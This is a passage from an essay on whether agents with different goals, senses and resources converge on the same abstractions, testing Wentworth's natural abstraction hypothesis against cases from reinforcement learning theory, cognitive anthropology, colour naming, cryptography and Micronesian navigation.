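Alex Altair suggested, in conversation with the essay's author, that small changes in goals might cause only small changes in abstractions. This holds on this board. If a third system has A's rule with the preferred colour of one corner cell reversed, it can use A's regions and lose a single point. But two simple goals can still lead to completely different abstractions. Nearly all of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways to assign each cell a preferred colour would be tedious to write down, but A's rule and B's rule each take one sentence, and their regions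 have nothing in common.

### Whether the regions are in the world

A commenter on the essay replied that the hypothesis is about abstractions available in nature, and that we first have to decide what counts as nature here. If nature is only the board, none of the four regions is a natural abstraction, because all of them come from the scoring rules. If nature includes the scoring rule in force, the halves are natural while A is playing, and the rim and inner square are natural while B is playing.

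The first option describes the board correctly. The game colours each cell independently, so no cell carries information about any other, and a large-scale summary has no redundant information to capture. The game is therefore a poor test of whether agents with different goals would share a world's objective abstractions, because this world has none. However, accepting this reply also means accepting that the summaries a player most needs may come from its goal and not from its surroundings.

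For a better test, suppose the game is changed so that at each restart one coin toss decides whether the top half is mostly black or mostly white, and a second toss does the same for the bottom half. A few cells from either half now reveal its main colour, so the main colour is approximately a natural latent over groups of cells. System B can still ignore it, because B sees the colour of every cell and has plenty of time to correct the wrong ones. If B could see only the cell under the cursor and had forty steps instead of a million, the main colours would help it decide where to go first. Whether B has a use for this abstraction therefore depends on what B can see and how many steps it has, even when the board and B's scoring rule stay the same.

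The same commenter also proposed letting both systems play on one board. The commenter expected each system, given enough ability to learn, to learn the other's regions, because it would need them to predict the other's moves. The count of cells supports this. The systems' target colours match in 18 of the 36 cells (the eight inner cells of the top half and the ten rim cells of the bottom half), and System A can leave those alone once they are right. System B will keep flipping the other 18 back, so A does much better if it has learned which cells B will flip.

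But A could store this knowledge in its own terms, by dividing the board into contested and uncontested cells, and never form the concept of a rim. Anyone who knows which half a cell is in and whether it is contested can work out whether it is on the rim, much as Hirsch's speakers can work out whether something is green from "gricular" and "grincular". The shared board gives A a reason to acquire the information in B's abstraction, but not necessarily the abstraction itself, and A has this reason only while B is playing.

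Wentworth agreed in his reply that a lack of convergence among systems with different goals is one of the standard findings that would falsify his hypothesis, provided the systems have fairly general capabilities, which A and B do not.

### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found flowers returns to the hive and dances, and the dance indicates the distance and direction of the flowers. Bees need this abstraction to collect nectar, but people can live next to a hive all their lives without it.

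The essay anticipates that defenders of the hypothesis will answer that a person can pick up the bees' abstraction from a short description, which would make it an impressive case of convergence between very different minds. It responds that its author would converge with honeybees only if he valued understanding them, and that even people who valued this highly needed years of study. Karl von Frisch, the zoologist who decoded the dance, believed for about two decades that bees used one dance for nectar and another for pollen. He corrected this in the 1940s, after finding that the form of the dance depended on distance.

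Each side has a good argument for a different version of convergence. The example supports the claim that agents *can* learn the same abstractions, since people can learn what the bees' dance means. It counts against the claim that they *do*, because hardly anyone learned this one until somebody took a special interest in bees.

Another commenter pointed out that people already had concepts of food, location and communication, which they had formed without any interest in honeybees. This explains why the description can be so short. But the bees' concepts match ours only approximately. Around 2000, Mandyam Srinivasan and others trained bees to fly to food through a narrow tunnel with patterned walls. After a flight of a few metres, the bees danced as if the food were well over a hundred metres away. They seem to judge distance by how much scenery passes their eyes, which is a good guide in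 the open country where they usually fly, but not in a tunnel.

### What a task requires an agent to keep apart

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, have a general theory of how much an agent can ignore. They usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the reward for each action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

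A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns every state s to a group φ(s). The agent treats two states as the same if φ puts them in the same group. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared five kinds, which differ in what two states s₁ and s₂ must have in common before the agent may merge them:

- The model: every action brings the same reward in both states and leads to each group with the same probability.
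- All values: every action has the same expected total reward in both states, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.
- Optimal values: Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a.
- The best action and its value.
- The best action alone.

The list runs from the strictest condition to the loosest, so an abstraction further down can merge more states. An agent that already has the right policy needs only the last kind. In the pixel game, a system that sweeps the board in a fixed order needs only the position of its cursor and whether the cell under the cursor has the wrong colour, so it can merge all boards that match on both. Systems A and B will merge different boards, because the wrong colour differs between them.

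*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a later paper by Walsh, Li and Littman, reports that an agent that plans with any of the first four kinds of abstraction will find a policy that is also optimal in the original task. With the last kind it may not, because states that call for the same action can differ in value, and a planner needs those values to compare the routes that lead to them. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, is sure to settle on the optimal policy with any of the first three kinds, but it can end up with a bad policy if the abstraction keeps only the best action. An agent that has to work out what to do therefore needs a more detailed summary than one that already knows, even when both have the same goal.

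Walsh and colleagues give an example in which the state consists of a position (X, Y) on a grid, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter can each take d values. The agent can raise either of them from any position, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. To preserve the optimal value of every action, the agent must keep track of X, Y and the colour. To preserve just the best action and its value, it needs only X and Y, and to preserve the best action alone it needs only X. If d is 100, the full description has 10,000 states for each position on the grid, the abstraction that keeps optimal values has 100, and the one that keeps the best action and its value has one. A planner that uses the smallest abstraction, X alone, ends up with a worse policy.

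Even the strictest of the five depends on the goal. It lets the agent ignore the counter, which affects neither the rewards nor the other variables. If every action always brought the same reward, the agent could merge all the states into one, however complicated the world was. "Preserving the model" therefore means preserving whatever could affect the reward. Wentworth's summary of the gear has to preserve whatever could affect distant parts of the machine, whether or not it affects any reward.

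These results show that an agent can leave out abstractions that are irrelevant to a task without doing any worse at it. They don't predict which abstractions a particular agent will learn, because it may still learn more than the task requires.

An agent with several tasks needs to keep more distinctions than an agent with one. Walsh and colleagues propose a method for reusing an abstraction: the agent solves a sample of related tasks and keeps every variable that mattered in at least one of them. On the pixel board, an agent that might have to play by either A's or B's rule would need both divisions, which together cut the board into four regions. But an agent that might face any of the 69 billion rules would have to treat every cell separately, and would have no abstraction left. Many goals lead to a shared summary only if they have something in common, so defenders who expect general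 capability to override differences of purpose need an argument that real goals have enough in common.

### Three kinds of tree expert

People have much more in common than A and B need to have, but their work gives them different uses for the same things. In *Categorization and Reasoning Among Tree Experts* (1997), the psychologist Douglas Medin and colleagues studied tree experts in the Chicago area who worked with trees for different reasons. According to Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, there were 24 of them: five taxonomists who worked mainly in research and education, nine landscapers who chose trees for particular settings, and ten maintenance workers who planted, pruned, treated and removed trees in public places. Each expert sorted 48 cards with the names of local species into as many groups as they liked, putting together the trees that "go together by nature".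 They then combined their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained each grouping.

Most groups in the whole sample were taxonomic, based on botanical relationships or the form of the plant. The taxonomists made no groups based on practical goals, while the landscapers made the most, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of attention. So different purposes added some categories without removing the ones the experts shared.

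This is decent evidence that some abstractions stay the same when people's purposes differ, although the design favoured agreement. The instruction to group things "by nature" encourages a botanical answer, and a landscaper might have sorted the cards differently if asked to prepare for a day's work. The species names also make some of the botanical groups easy to identify, because 15 of the 48 end in the word "oak", "maple", "pine", "elm" or "birch". The names are not a complete guide, since the box elder is botanically a maple.

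People who agree on what belongs to a category may still organise it differently. Lynch and colleagues asked the same kinds of expert, and 20 undergraduates, to rate how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was. The students gave high ratings to familiar trees, while the experts preferred very tall trees and gave low ratings to weedy ones. The Amur maple, a small tree, came first for the students and 46th for the experts, who put the white oak first. Neither group's ratings fit a standard psychological account, in which the best example of a category is the one most similar to the other members and the ratings would therefore reflect the trees themselves.

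The experts also differed in how they reasoned. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, asked them which of two new diseases, each affecting a pair of tree species, was likely to affect more of the other kinds of tree. In one problem, the first disease affected the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, and the second affected two kinds of birch. Someone who reasons from the botanical classification should choose the first, because a disease that affects two very different trees can probably affect many of those in between. The taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and the landscapers 71%, but the maintenance workers only 27%, well below chance. In the birch problem, almost all of the maintenance workers chose the birch disease, often because birches catch diseases easily and are planted everywhere, which gives the disease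 many opportunities to spread.

The maintenance workers were using a different model of how a disease spreads from tree to tree, not making a mistake. Their model may well be the better one for a disease that spreads by contact. They also knew the botanical groups and had used them in their sorting. In this case, people agreed about which categories exist but made opposite predictions, so someone who had seen only the sorted cards would have overestimated how alike the three professions think.

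Purpose may not be the whole explanation, because the professions, unlike the two systems in the pixel game, differ in more than their goals. Coley and colleagues found no reliable difference between experts with and without a college degree, but they suspected that how people had learned about trees mattered. Taxonomists and landscapers had probably learned more from formal teaching, and maintenance workers more on the job.

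### Itza' Maya and American students

Alejandro López and colleagues (1997), in *The Tree of Life*, had already compared people whose lives have much less in common. The Itza' Maya farm, hunt and gather in Guatemala's Petén rainforest and know its animals well. University of Michigan students mostly know local mammals from school, zoos and television. As Coley and colleagues describe the study, members of each group sorted cards for the mammals of their own region, and people within each group largely agreed. The students sorted mainly by form, especially size, while the Itza' often sorted by way of life. Many Itza' put monkeys with kinkajous and coatis, which also climb trees, and kept the otter apart because it lives in water.

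The researchers then used each group's sorting to write problems about diseases on an island. For example, if wolves and deer have one disease, and wolves and coyotes have another, which disease do all the other mammals have? The students chose the disease of the more varied pair in 96% of cases, and the Itza' in 35%. The Itza' did as well as the students on other hypothetical problems, and they understood the value of a varied sample, since they preferred to check corn cobs from two different bags before buying. But they knew too much about the animals to ignore how an invented disease might spread among them. One woman thought that rats and mice would spread a disease further than tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice live close together. She thought tapirs and squirrels could probably only have caught the same disease from something that had bitten both, such as a bat.

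The groups agreed closely in another respect. Most people can place an organism in nested categories, such as white oak, oak, tree and plant. Coley and colleagues wanted to know at which level people expect members of a category to share hidden properties. They asked Northwestern University students questions such as how likely it is that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout do, and asked the Itza' similar questions about diseases. The two groups gave nearly identical answers. Both were confident in conclusions about all oaks or all trout, and much less confident in conclusions about all trees or all fish.

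The students had little use for the category, so their agreement with the Itza' looks like strong evidence for convergence, but they may not have discovered the category independently. In a separate survey, fewer than half of Northwestern students had any familiarity with the names of the alder, the linden and several other trees that grow around the campus. They can hardly have learned from experience that "oak" is a better basis for prediction than "tree". Coley and colleagues suggest that they got the idea from language, since trees usually have single-word names down to the level of "oak" and compound names such as "red oak" below it. If so, the students inherited the abstraction from earlier speakers who did need to tell trees apart.

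Atran, Estin and colleagues offer another explanation. They regard the differences between the two peoples as secondary, and attribute the agreement to a special way of learning about living things, which may have evolved. In their view, it leads people everywhere to assume that each basic kind of plant or animal has a hidden nature that causes its visible properties. This too would make the agreement partly a fact about human brains. Neither explanation rules out a contribution from the world, because a language or a brain that divided plants at random would have been of little use. But we can't tell from these studies whether a mind with a different history would settle on the same level.

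The samples also limit the conclusions one can draw. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, acknowledge that López and colleagues did not choose their Itza' participants at random. The participants were elders who spoke Itza', a dying language, while a typical member of the community mainly speaks Spanish. The elders differed from the students in age, schooling, literacy, livelihood and what they wanted from the forest.

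### Many classifications of the same organisms

The philosopher John Dupré thinks that disagreements like these are what we should expect even if the categories are real. In *Natural Kinds and Biological Taxa* (1981) and *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he argued that there are many legitimate ways of dividing up living things. Each picks out genuine similarities, and which of them matter depends on the purpose of the person classifying. He called this view promiscuous realism. One of his examples was the lily family, in which botanists at the time included onions and garlic. No cook or gardener would call an onion a lily, and Dupré saw no reason why they should defer to the botanists. (Botanists have since moved onions and garlic to another family, along with some of the plants that gardeners do call lilies.)

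The box elder shows how this could work for the Chicago experts. By ancestry it belongs with the sugar maple, which they ranked as the second-best example of a tree. But it scores nearly as high for weediness as the tree of heaven, and they ranked the box elder 45th. Its ancestry and its weak wood are both facts about the tree, but a botanist studying evolution needs to know about its ancestry, while someone who has to clear branches off the road after a storm needs to know about its weak wood.

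If Dupré is right, an objective set of abstractions is a large collection of overlapping categories, and an agent's goals determine which ones it picks out. This is consistent with the weakest version of convergence, but not with the claim that agents will rely on the same categories, unless a few categories are useful for nearly every purpose.

The tree studies suggest that some are. A species or genus is useful to many people because its members have inherited very many properties together. Botanists, landscapers and maintenance workers who know that a tree is an oak can all predict its leaves, wood, seeds and many of its diseases. They can predict much less from knowing that it is a "shade tree", and few people outside landscaping need that category. Dupré's pluralism is more convincing for categories like "shade tree", and for larger groupings such as the climbing mammals of the Itza',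 than for oaks and trout.

How much agents with different purposes agree on a category therefore depends on how many unrelated predictions it supports. People seem to agree considerably on basic kinds of plant and animal, but much less on broader groups, what counts as a good example, and what conclusions to draw. The people studied also had human eyes and brains and had grown up speaking a language that already named the basic kinds, so the studies probably overstate how much minds with only the trees in common would agree.

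## Agents that cannot observe, store or compute it

An agent that needs an abstraction may still be unable to get it. Its senses may miss the relevant differences, or it may lack the memory to store the summary, the computing power to work it out, or the background knowledge that led others to it. Some of these obstacles only delay the agent. Let t(c, a) be the earliest time that agent c uses abstraction a. If t(c, a) is finite, the agent is late, as Einstein was while he lacked the mathematics of curved spaces. If c could go on forever without using a, the divergence is permanent. Defenders of convergence can accept long delays, so it matters whether more time would remove each obstacle.

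### A black-and-white camera

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems that look at the same scene, have the same goals and are equally free to explore. They differ only in that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If the first system forms the abstraction "blue" and the second does not, most defenders of Wentworth's hypothesis will not be troubled, because the camera obviously explains the difference. The author suspects that, for any abstraction, one could build a system whose senses prevent it from forming that abstraction.

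A colour camera records three numbers at each point of the picture, for red, green and blue light. A common formula for turning them into a single shade of grey is

0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A bright red (R = 255) and a darkish green (G = 130), with their other values at zero, both convert to a grey value of 76. A red ball could therefore look exactly like the leaf next to it, and no analysis of the grey picture would separate them.

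The system can move about and handle things, though. If it holds a piece of red glass in front of the lens, the ball stays bright and the leaf goes nearly black. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell showed an audience a colour picture of a tartan ribbon, made by combining three black-and-white photographs taken through red, green and blue filters. A system that did the same would recover most of what the colour camera records, and would eventually acquire "blue". If it can't put anything in front of its lens, it may never acquire it.

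Maxwell could see colours, so he knew what he was trying to recover. Wentworth's reply to the essay uses examples that people can't see. Infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves and radio waves all became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. He concludes that agents don't need similar senses to converge, but that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be.

The history supports him. William Herschel found infrared in 1800, when a thermometer just past the red end of the Sun's spectrum warmed up. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s and detected them by the tiny sparks they caused. In both cases the invisible radiation affected something people could see, and any agent that wants to extend its senses depends on such effects. Neutrinos have almost none. Tens of billions of them from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of the Earth each second, but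 nobody detected a neutrino of any kind until 1956, 26 years after Wolfgang Pauli suggested they exist. So Soto's point about gases, that a summary depends on what the observer can track, is right at any given moment, but an observer may become able to track more.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The essay also mentions a deaf and blind person whose only sense is smell, and who would presumably form different abstractions from a sighted person who can't smell. A commenter objected that in practice deafblind people use the same abstractions as everyone else. Some have learned to follow speech by the Tadoma method, resting a hand on the speaker's face to feel its movements. The objection is partly right, and psychologists have measured how far it holds for people born blind.

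In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. They also scored how briefly and consistently the sighted participants described their piles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

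| | Correlation between blind and sighted sortings | How consistently the sighted described their piles |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape** | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| **Skin texture** | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| **Colour** | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is by far the easiest aspect of appearance to put into words. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is.

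The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Nearly all of them knew that pigeons have feathers, but 30% thought that elephants have fur and 50% thought that hippos do, as one might infer from knowing that both are land mammals. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said they have scales, while 75% of the sighted participants said they have skin.

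A person can infer an animal's shape from many other facts about it, so blind people can still know it. Colour is harder to infer because it is much less related to those facts. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white. This is roughly what the theory of redundant information predicts, and I think it is some of the better evidence that redundancy matters to what people learn. However, blind and sighted people's judgments match well only for broad groups of animals. Both judged elephants and giraffes to be taller than kangaroos and lions, but only sighted people reliably ranked giraffes above elephants.

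A second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), tested what people understand about colour itself. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half of the 20 blind participants said that bananas were yellow, while nearly all of the 19 sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought two books might well differ. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem that supplies power, which neither group could have remembered. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher on both studies, concluded in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people passes on a deep understanding of colour better than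 arbitrary colour facts.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked blind and sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to objects that work better when they are colourful, and blind participants explained, for example, that bright colours in a storybook catch a child's attention. A text-only version of the language model GPT-4, which has no senses, gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with those of each group. Its explanation for the manual referred to manuals it had "seen", wording it must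 have learned from text by people who had seen them.

That phrase points to the main weakness of these studies as evidence for convergence, which is that the blind participants grew up among sighted people and learned a language full of colour words. If everyone had always been blind, physicists might eventually have discovered that surfaces reflect different wavelengths of light. But they would have had much less reason to group the wavelengths into blue, green and yellow, because those groups depend heavily on the three types of colour receptor in the human eye. Wentworth's reply therefore works better for "wavelength" than for "blue". Similarly, people who learned about infrared acquired a concept from physics, not the ability to register it as a snake or a thermal camera might.

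Blind people also rely less on the colour facts they do know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Blind and sighted people may be more alike in how they represent objects they can pick up. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people produced silent gestures for animals less often than sighted people did, but found no such difference for things people handle, such as bananas.

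More years of the same experience would probably not close these gaps, since the participants were adults who had heard about animals all their lives, but more reason to care about the subject might. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are, and left open whether blind and sighted bird experts would agree more. The missing facts are easy to supply, since a blind person with a device that names colours can check a banana's colour in a second.

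### Seventy-two rules or four

An agent that can observe everything may still not form abstractions if it has no need to save memory. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with the six-by-six board, where System A's goal is to have black cells in the top half and white cells in the bottom half. One program for this is a look-up table with a rule for each colour of each of the 36 cells, or 72 rules in total. For example, if the cursor is on the first cell and the cell is white, the program flips it and moves on; if the cell is black, it just moves on. A shorter program needs only 4 rules, one for each colour in each half, plus a definition of the two halves, such as "the top half is the first three rows". Both programs get a perfect score, but only the second contains the abstraction "top half".

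A training process that heavily penalises long programs would probably produce the second program, and one with no such penalty could easily produce the look-up table. More time wouldn't make the two systems agree, because the look-up table already plays perfectly and learning about halves couldn't raise its score. This is the clearest case of permanent divergence so far, and the two systems don't differ in senses, surroundings or goals.

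It is also a very small world. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the table would need two million rules, while the other program would still need four. Wentworth's reply to the essay, that doing without natural abstractions takes too many resources, relies on this kind of growth. He thinks it might take exponentially more computation, exponentially more data, or both.

Even the 72 rules involve some abstraction. They depend only on the cell under the cursor, so they treat boards alike whenever that cell is the same. A table with a separate entry for every possible board and cursor position would have 36 × 2³⁶ entries, about 2.5 trillion. A player that had to learn each entry by trial and error would have to meet every situation at least once, which would take at least about 2.5 million games at a million steps per game. Limited experience can therefore push an agent towards abstraction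 even when its memory is unlimited.

Some agents, at the other extreme, have too little memory. The essay's example is a tarantula that attends lectures on Bulgarian history and then wins the presidency of Bulgaria. It would still have no concept of Bulgaria, or at least not ours, because a spider's nervous system can't support one, however many times it heard the lectures.

### How much to keep

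Most agents are somewhere between the tarantula and the unlimited table, and need to keep some information and drop the rest. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek put this choice in mathematical form as the *information bottleneck*. Let X be the state of a system, Y whatever the agent wants to predict, and T the summary of X that the agent stores. The best summary is the one that minimises

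I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the system, which is the memory it uses. The second term contains the number of bits the summary provides about Y, and each of those bits offsets β bits of memory.

Suppose a farmer's notes contain two unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true on half of all days. The first correctly predicts whether tomorrow will be wet 95% of the time, and the second correctly predicts whether it will be windy 80% of the time. Half of all days are wet, and half are windy. Each fact takes one bit to store. The first gives 0.71 bits of information about tomorrow's weather, and the second gives 0.28. If the farmer must either keep each fact whole or drop it, the first is worth keeping when β is above 1.4, and the second when β is above 3.6.

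A farmer with β = 2 will therefore keep one fact, and a neighbour with β = 4 will keep both, although they live in the same climate and want the same forecasts. Neither will keep anything else from the notes. This fits the weakest version of convergence, because one farmer keeps a subset of what the other keeps. The first farmer would choose differently if notebooks were cheaper, but not if given more time.

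According to *Natural Abstractions*, a variant of this method that looks for the summary with the least entropy is quite similar in motivation to Wentworth's search for redundant information. But the bottleneck can't be calculated from facts about the system alone, because it also depends on Y and β, which both describe the agent.

### Colour words in 111 languages

Languages give a real example of this trade-off, because a large vocabulary is more precise but takes more effort to learn and use. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Efficient compression in human color naming and its evolution*. They used data from English and from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips. In their model, a speaker has a rough idea of a colour in mind (X) and chooses a word (T), and the listener tries to work out the colour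 (Y) from the word.

For any number of bits, one can calculate the greatest accuracy a vocabulary could achieve. These maximums form a curve that no language can cross. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages came close to the curve but were at different points along it. English, with eleven basic colour words, is further along than a language with four or five. The model also reproduced much of the shape of actual categories, including their blurred edges.

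The languages therefore share a trade-off but not a set of categories, and some of them differ in more than how finely they divide colours. Many use one word for both green and blue, and a defender of convergence could say that their speakers have the same categories as English speakers at a lower resolution, since the categories in the model mostly split as β increases. But splitting the categories of the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea would not produce the English ones. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff reported in 2000 that the Berinmo have five basic colour words, and that the boundary between two of them runs through the middle of what English speakers call green.

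Later work has weakened the idea of a single limit for all languages. The 2018 model assumed that how often people need to mention a given colour is about the same in every language. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) estimated these needs separately for 130 languages. They found that people need some colours up to thirty times as much as others, and that the needs differ between languages, partly depending on where the speakers live and what grows there. So the best vocabulary for one community may not be the best for another, even if the two vocabularies are equally complex.

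Efficiency may not be enough to explain the colour categories either. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier simulated speakers who communicate about colours and pass their language on to new learners. These speakers developed efficient vocabularies that resembled human ones. Simulations in which speakers only communicated, or only passed on their language, showed this less clearly. This suggests that the human categories depend partly on how each generation learns a language from the one before.

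All this work also assumes human colour vision, because it measures the distance between colours by how different they look to people. A species with different eyes would have a different curve. The results are good evidence that limited memory leads human languages towards efficient summaries, but they give little reason to expect the same summaries from a mind that sees differently.

### Information that an agent has but cannot extract

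Mutual information measures how much an agent could infer if it had unlimited computing power. A real agent may have stored everything relevant to a quantity and still be unable to compute it. One-way permutations, from cryptography, are an extreme example. A permutation π maps each n-bit string to an n-bit string, with no two strings mapped to the same one. It is one-way if π(x) is easy to compute from x, but no fast method can recover x from π(x) except in a negligible fraction of cases.

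The best-known candidate comes from the RSA system of encryption. Multiply two suitable prime numbers to get N. To transform a number x below N, cube it, divide by N and keep the remainder. If N is 33 (3 × 11), then 5 becomes 26, because 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. When N is this small, one can recover x by trying every possibility. If N has 600 digits, a computer can still transform x almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover x on an ordinary computer without knowing the two primes.

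Suppose that one part of a system displays a random x and another part displays π(x). The second part determines the first, so H(x | π(x)) = 0. By Wentworth and Lorell's definition, x is an exact natural latent over the two parts, since each part determines x and the parts are independent given x. Yet an agent that sees only the second part can't find x. With RSA, it can't even tell whether x is odd, because cryptographers have proved that anyone who could guess this noticeably better than chance could also recover all of x.

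This limits the practical significance of the theorem that natural latents are unique. π(x) is a natural latent over the same parts, and the theorem correctly implies that x and π(x) contain the same information under different labels. But while an agent that thinks in terms of x can easily work out what another agent means by π(x), the other agent can't in practice work out what the first means by x. By contrast, anyone can convert between Celsius and Fahrenheit in either direction.

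Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that takes this into account, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It refers to a class V of predictors that an agent is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. Usable information is the difference between the two, and unlike mutual information, it can increase when someone processes a message. A clerk who decrypts a telegram adds no information in the ordinary mathematical sense, but makes the telegram far more useful to the next reader. The telephone theorem's rule that passing a message on can't add information therefore fails for usable information, so the information that survives at a distance can depend on the reader.

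This example should not be given too much weight, because nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, and a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. Most of what people want to know about gears and trees is also much easier to extract than the contents of an encrypted message. But milder cases occur in nature. A protein's amino acid sequence largely determines the shape into which it folds. Biochemists had strong evidence of this by the 1960s, but they had no generally accurate way to calculate the shape until DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in 2020, which had learned from more than a hundred thousand shapes that people had already measured.

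For proteins, the obstacle was a delay of about sixty years. The one-way permutation is strictly a delay too, because an agent can try every possible x until one works. But if x has 256 bits and the agent checks a billion billion candidates per second, trying them all would take more than 10⁵¹ years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Here t(c, a) is finite, but for predicting which abstractions actual minds will use, the divergence is in practice permanent.

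### The canoe that stands still

Differences in background knowledge may be the hardest to classify, because it is often unclear whether one tradition knows less than another or just knows different things. In *Understanding Micronesian Navigation* (1983) and *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins examined a good case, the navigators from the Caroline Islands who steer by picturing a third island. They are Micronesian, although people often call them Polynesian.

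A Western navigator plots the ship's movement on a chart of fixed land, while a Carolinian navigator treats the canoe as standing still beneath the stars as the islands move past it. He chooses a reference island to one side of the route, usually too far away to see, and keeps track of which star's rising or setting point it lies under. During the voyage, the reference island slides backwards along the horizon from one star's point to the next. He measures his progress by counting these steps, each called an *etak*.

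For example, suppose the destination is 100 miles due east and the reference island is 50 miles north of the halfway point. The island's bearing starts at north-east and ends at north-west. If the horizon had 32 evenly spaced star points (the real ones are uneven), the island would pass through eight intervals. The middle ones would each take about 10 miles of sailing and the outermost ones about 17. The navigator can use his speed and the time elapsed to judge how far the bearing has shifted, without any unit like the mile.

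The two methods have the same geometry. If **c** is the canoe's position on a chart and **r** is the reference island's, the Western navigator holds **r** still and changes **c**. The Carolinian puts the canoe at zero and the island at **r** − **c**. The island's direction from the canoe depends only on **r** − **c**, so both navigators agree on it, and converting between their frames takes one subtraction. Hutchins concluded that the two traditions solve the same problem but represent it differently and perform different calculations.

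The subtraction is harder to think through than to write down. David Lewis, a sailor who studied navigation in the Pacific, once drew the Carolinian navigator Hipour a diagram showing that an island must lie where its known bearings from two other islands cross. Hipour couldn't make sense of it. Another navigator, Beiong, eventually understood it by imagining himself sailing between the two islands in both directions at once.

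Both traditions are old and both work, and neither looks like an early stage of the other. In 1976 Mau Piailug, from the Carolinian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* more than 2,000 miles from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. A chart is very useful to someone who has paper and a compass and wants to visit unfamiliar coasts, but someone who has to remember everything and mostly sails between known islands may do better with the stars. Another few centuries of successful voyages would have given the Carolinians little reason to invent the chart, just as another million games would not push the look-up table towards the top half.

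Defenders of convergence can answer that both navigators have the same information in different forms, and that translating between these forms takes little computation in either direction, unlike with the one-way permutation. That is a good answer if convergence only requires shared information, but Wentworth's hypothesis is about the abstractions that agents use, and each navigator's frame affected what he found obvious. Lewis could see at once that two bearings fix the position of an island. Beiong had to make two imaginary voyages to reach the same conclusion, and he did so because a visitor had shown him a diagram, not because of his experience at sea.

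## Arguments that capable agents must converge

The Carolinian and Western navigators use different methods, and both find their islands without much effort. This poses a difficulty for Wentworth's main argument for convergence, because he holds that reasoning which is correct and takes little effort has to use the natural abstractions.

### Cheap and correct

In his November 2024 reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth compared the ways an agent can reason about a system. It can work at a lower level without abstractions, which gives correct answers but takes a lot of resources. It can use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, which takes few resources but leads to wrong predictions and poor decisions. He argued that an agent can get correct answers with few resources only by using the natural abstractions, so any agent that has limited resources and needs correct answers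 should end up with them.

A litre of air illustrates the resource demands he has in mind. It contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each takes six numbers. Even at one byte per number, that is 1.5 × 10²³ bytes, probably more than all the world's computers can store. Pressure, volume and temperature fit in a few bytes and predict the gas's later state about as well.

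But this argument compares using natural abstractions with using none, while an agent usually has to choose between abstractions. Wentworth also needs the claim that every other abstraction is either wrong or takes more resources to use. The two navigators' frames are a counterexample unless they count as one abstraction in two forms, and if they do, we learn less from the argument about how an agent will think.

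Whether agents converge also depends on what they have to be correct about. In the pixel game, System A never makes a mistake using only the top and bottom halves, because nothing it does depends on the rim. An agent with a narrow job can be efficient and correct with an abstraction that no other agent needs. Wentworth therefore limits his claim to agents with fairly general abilities.

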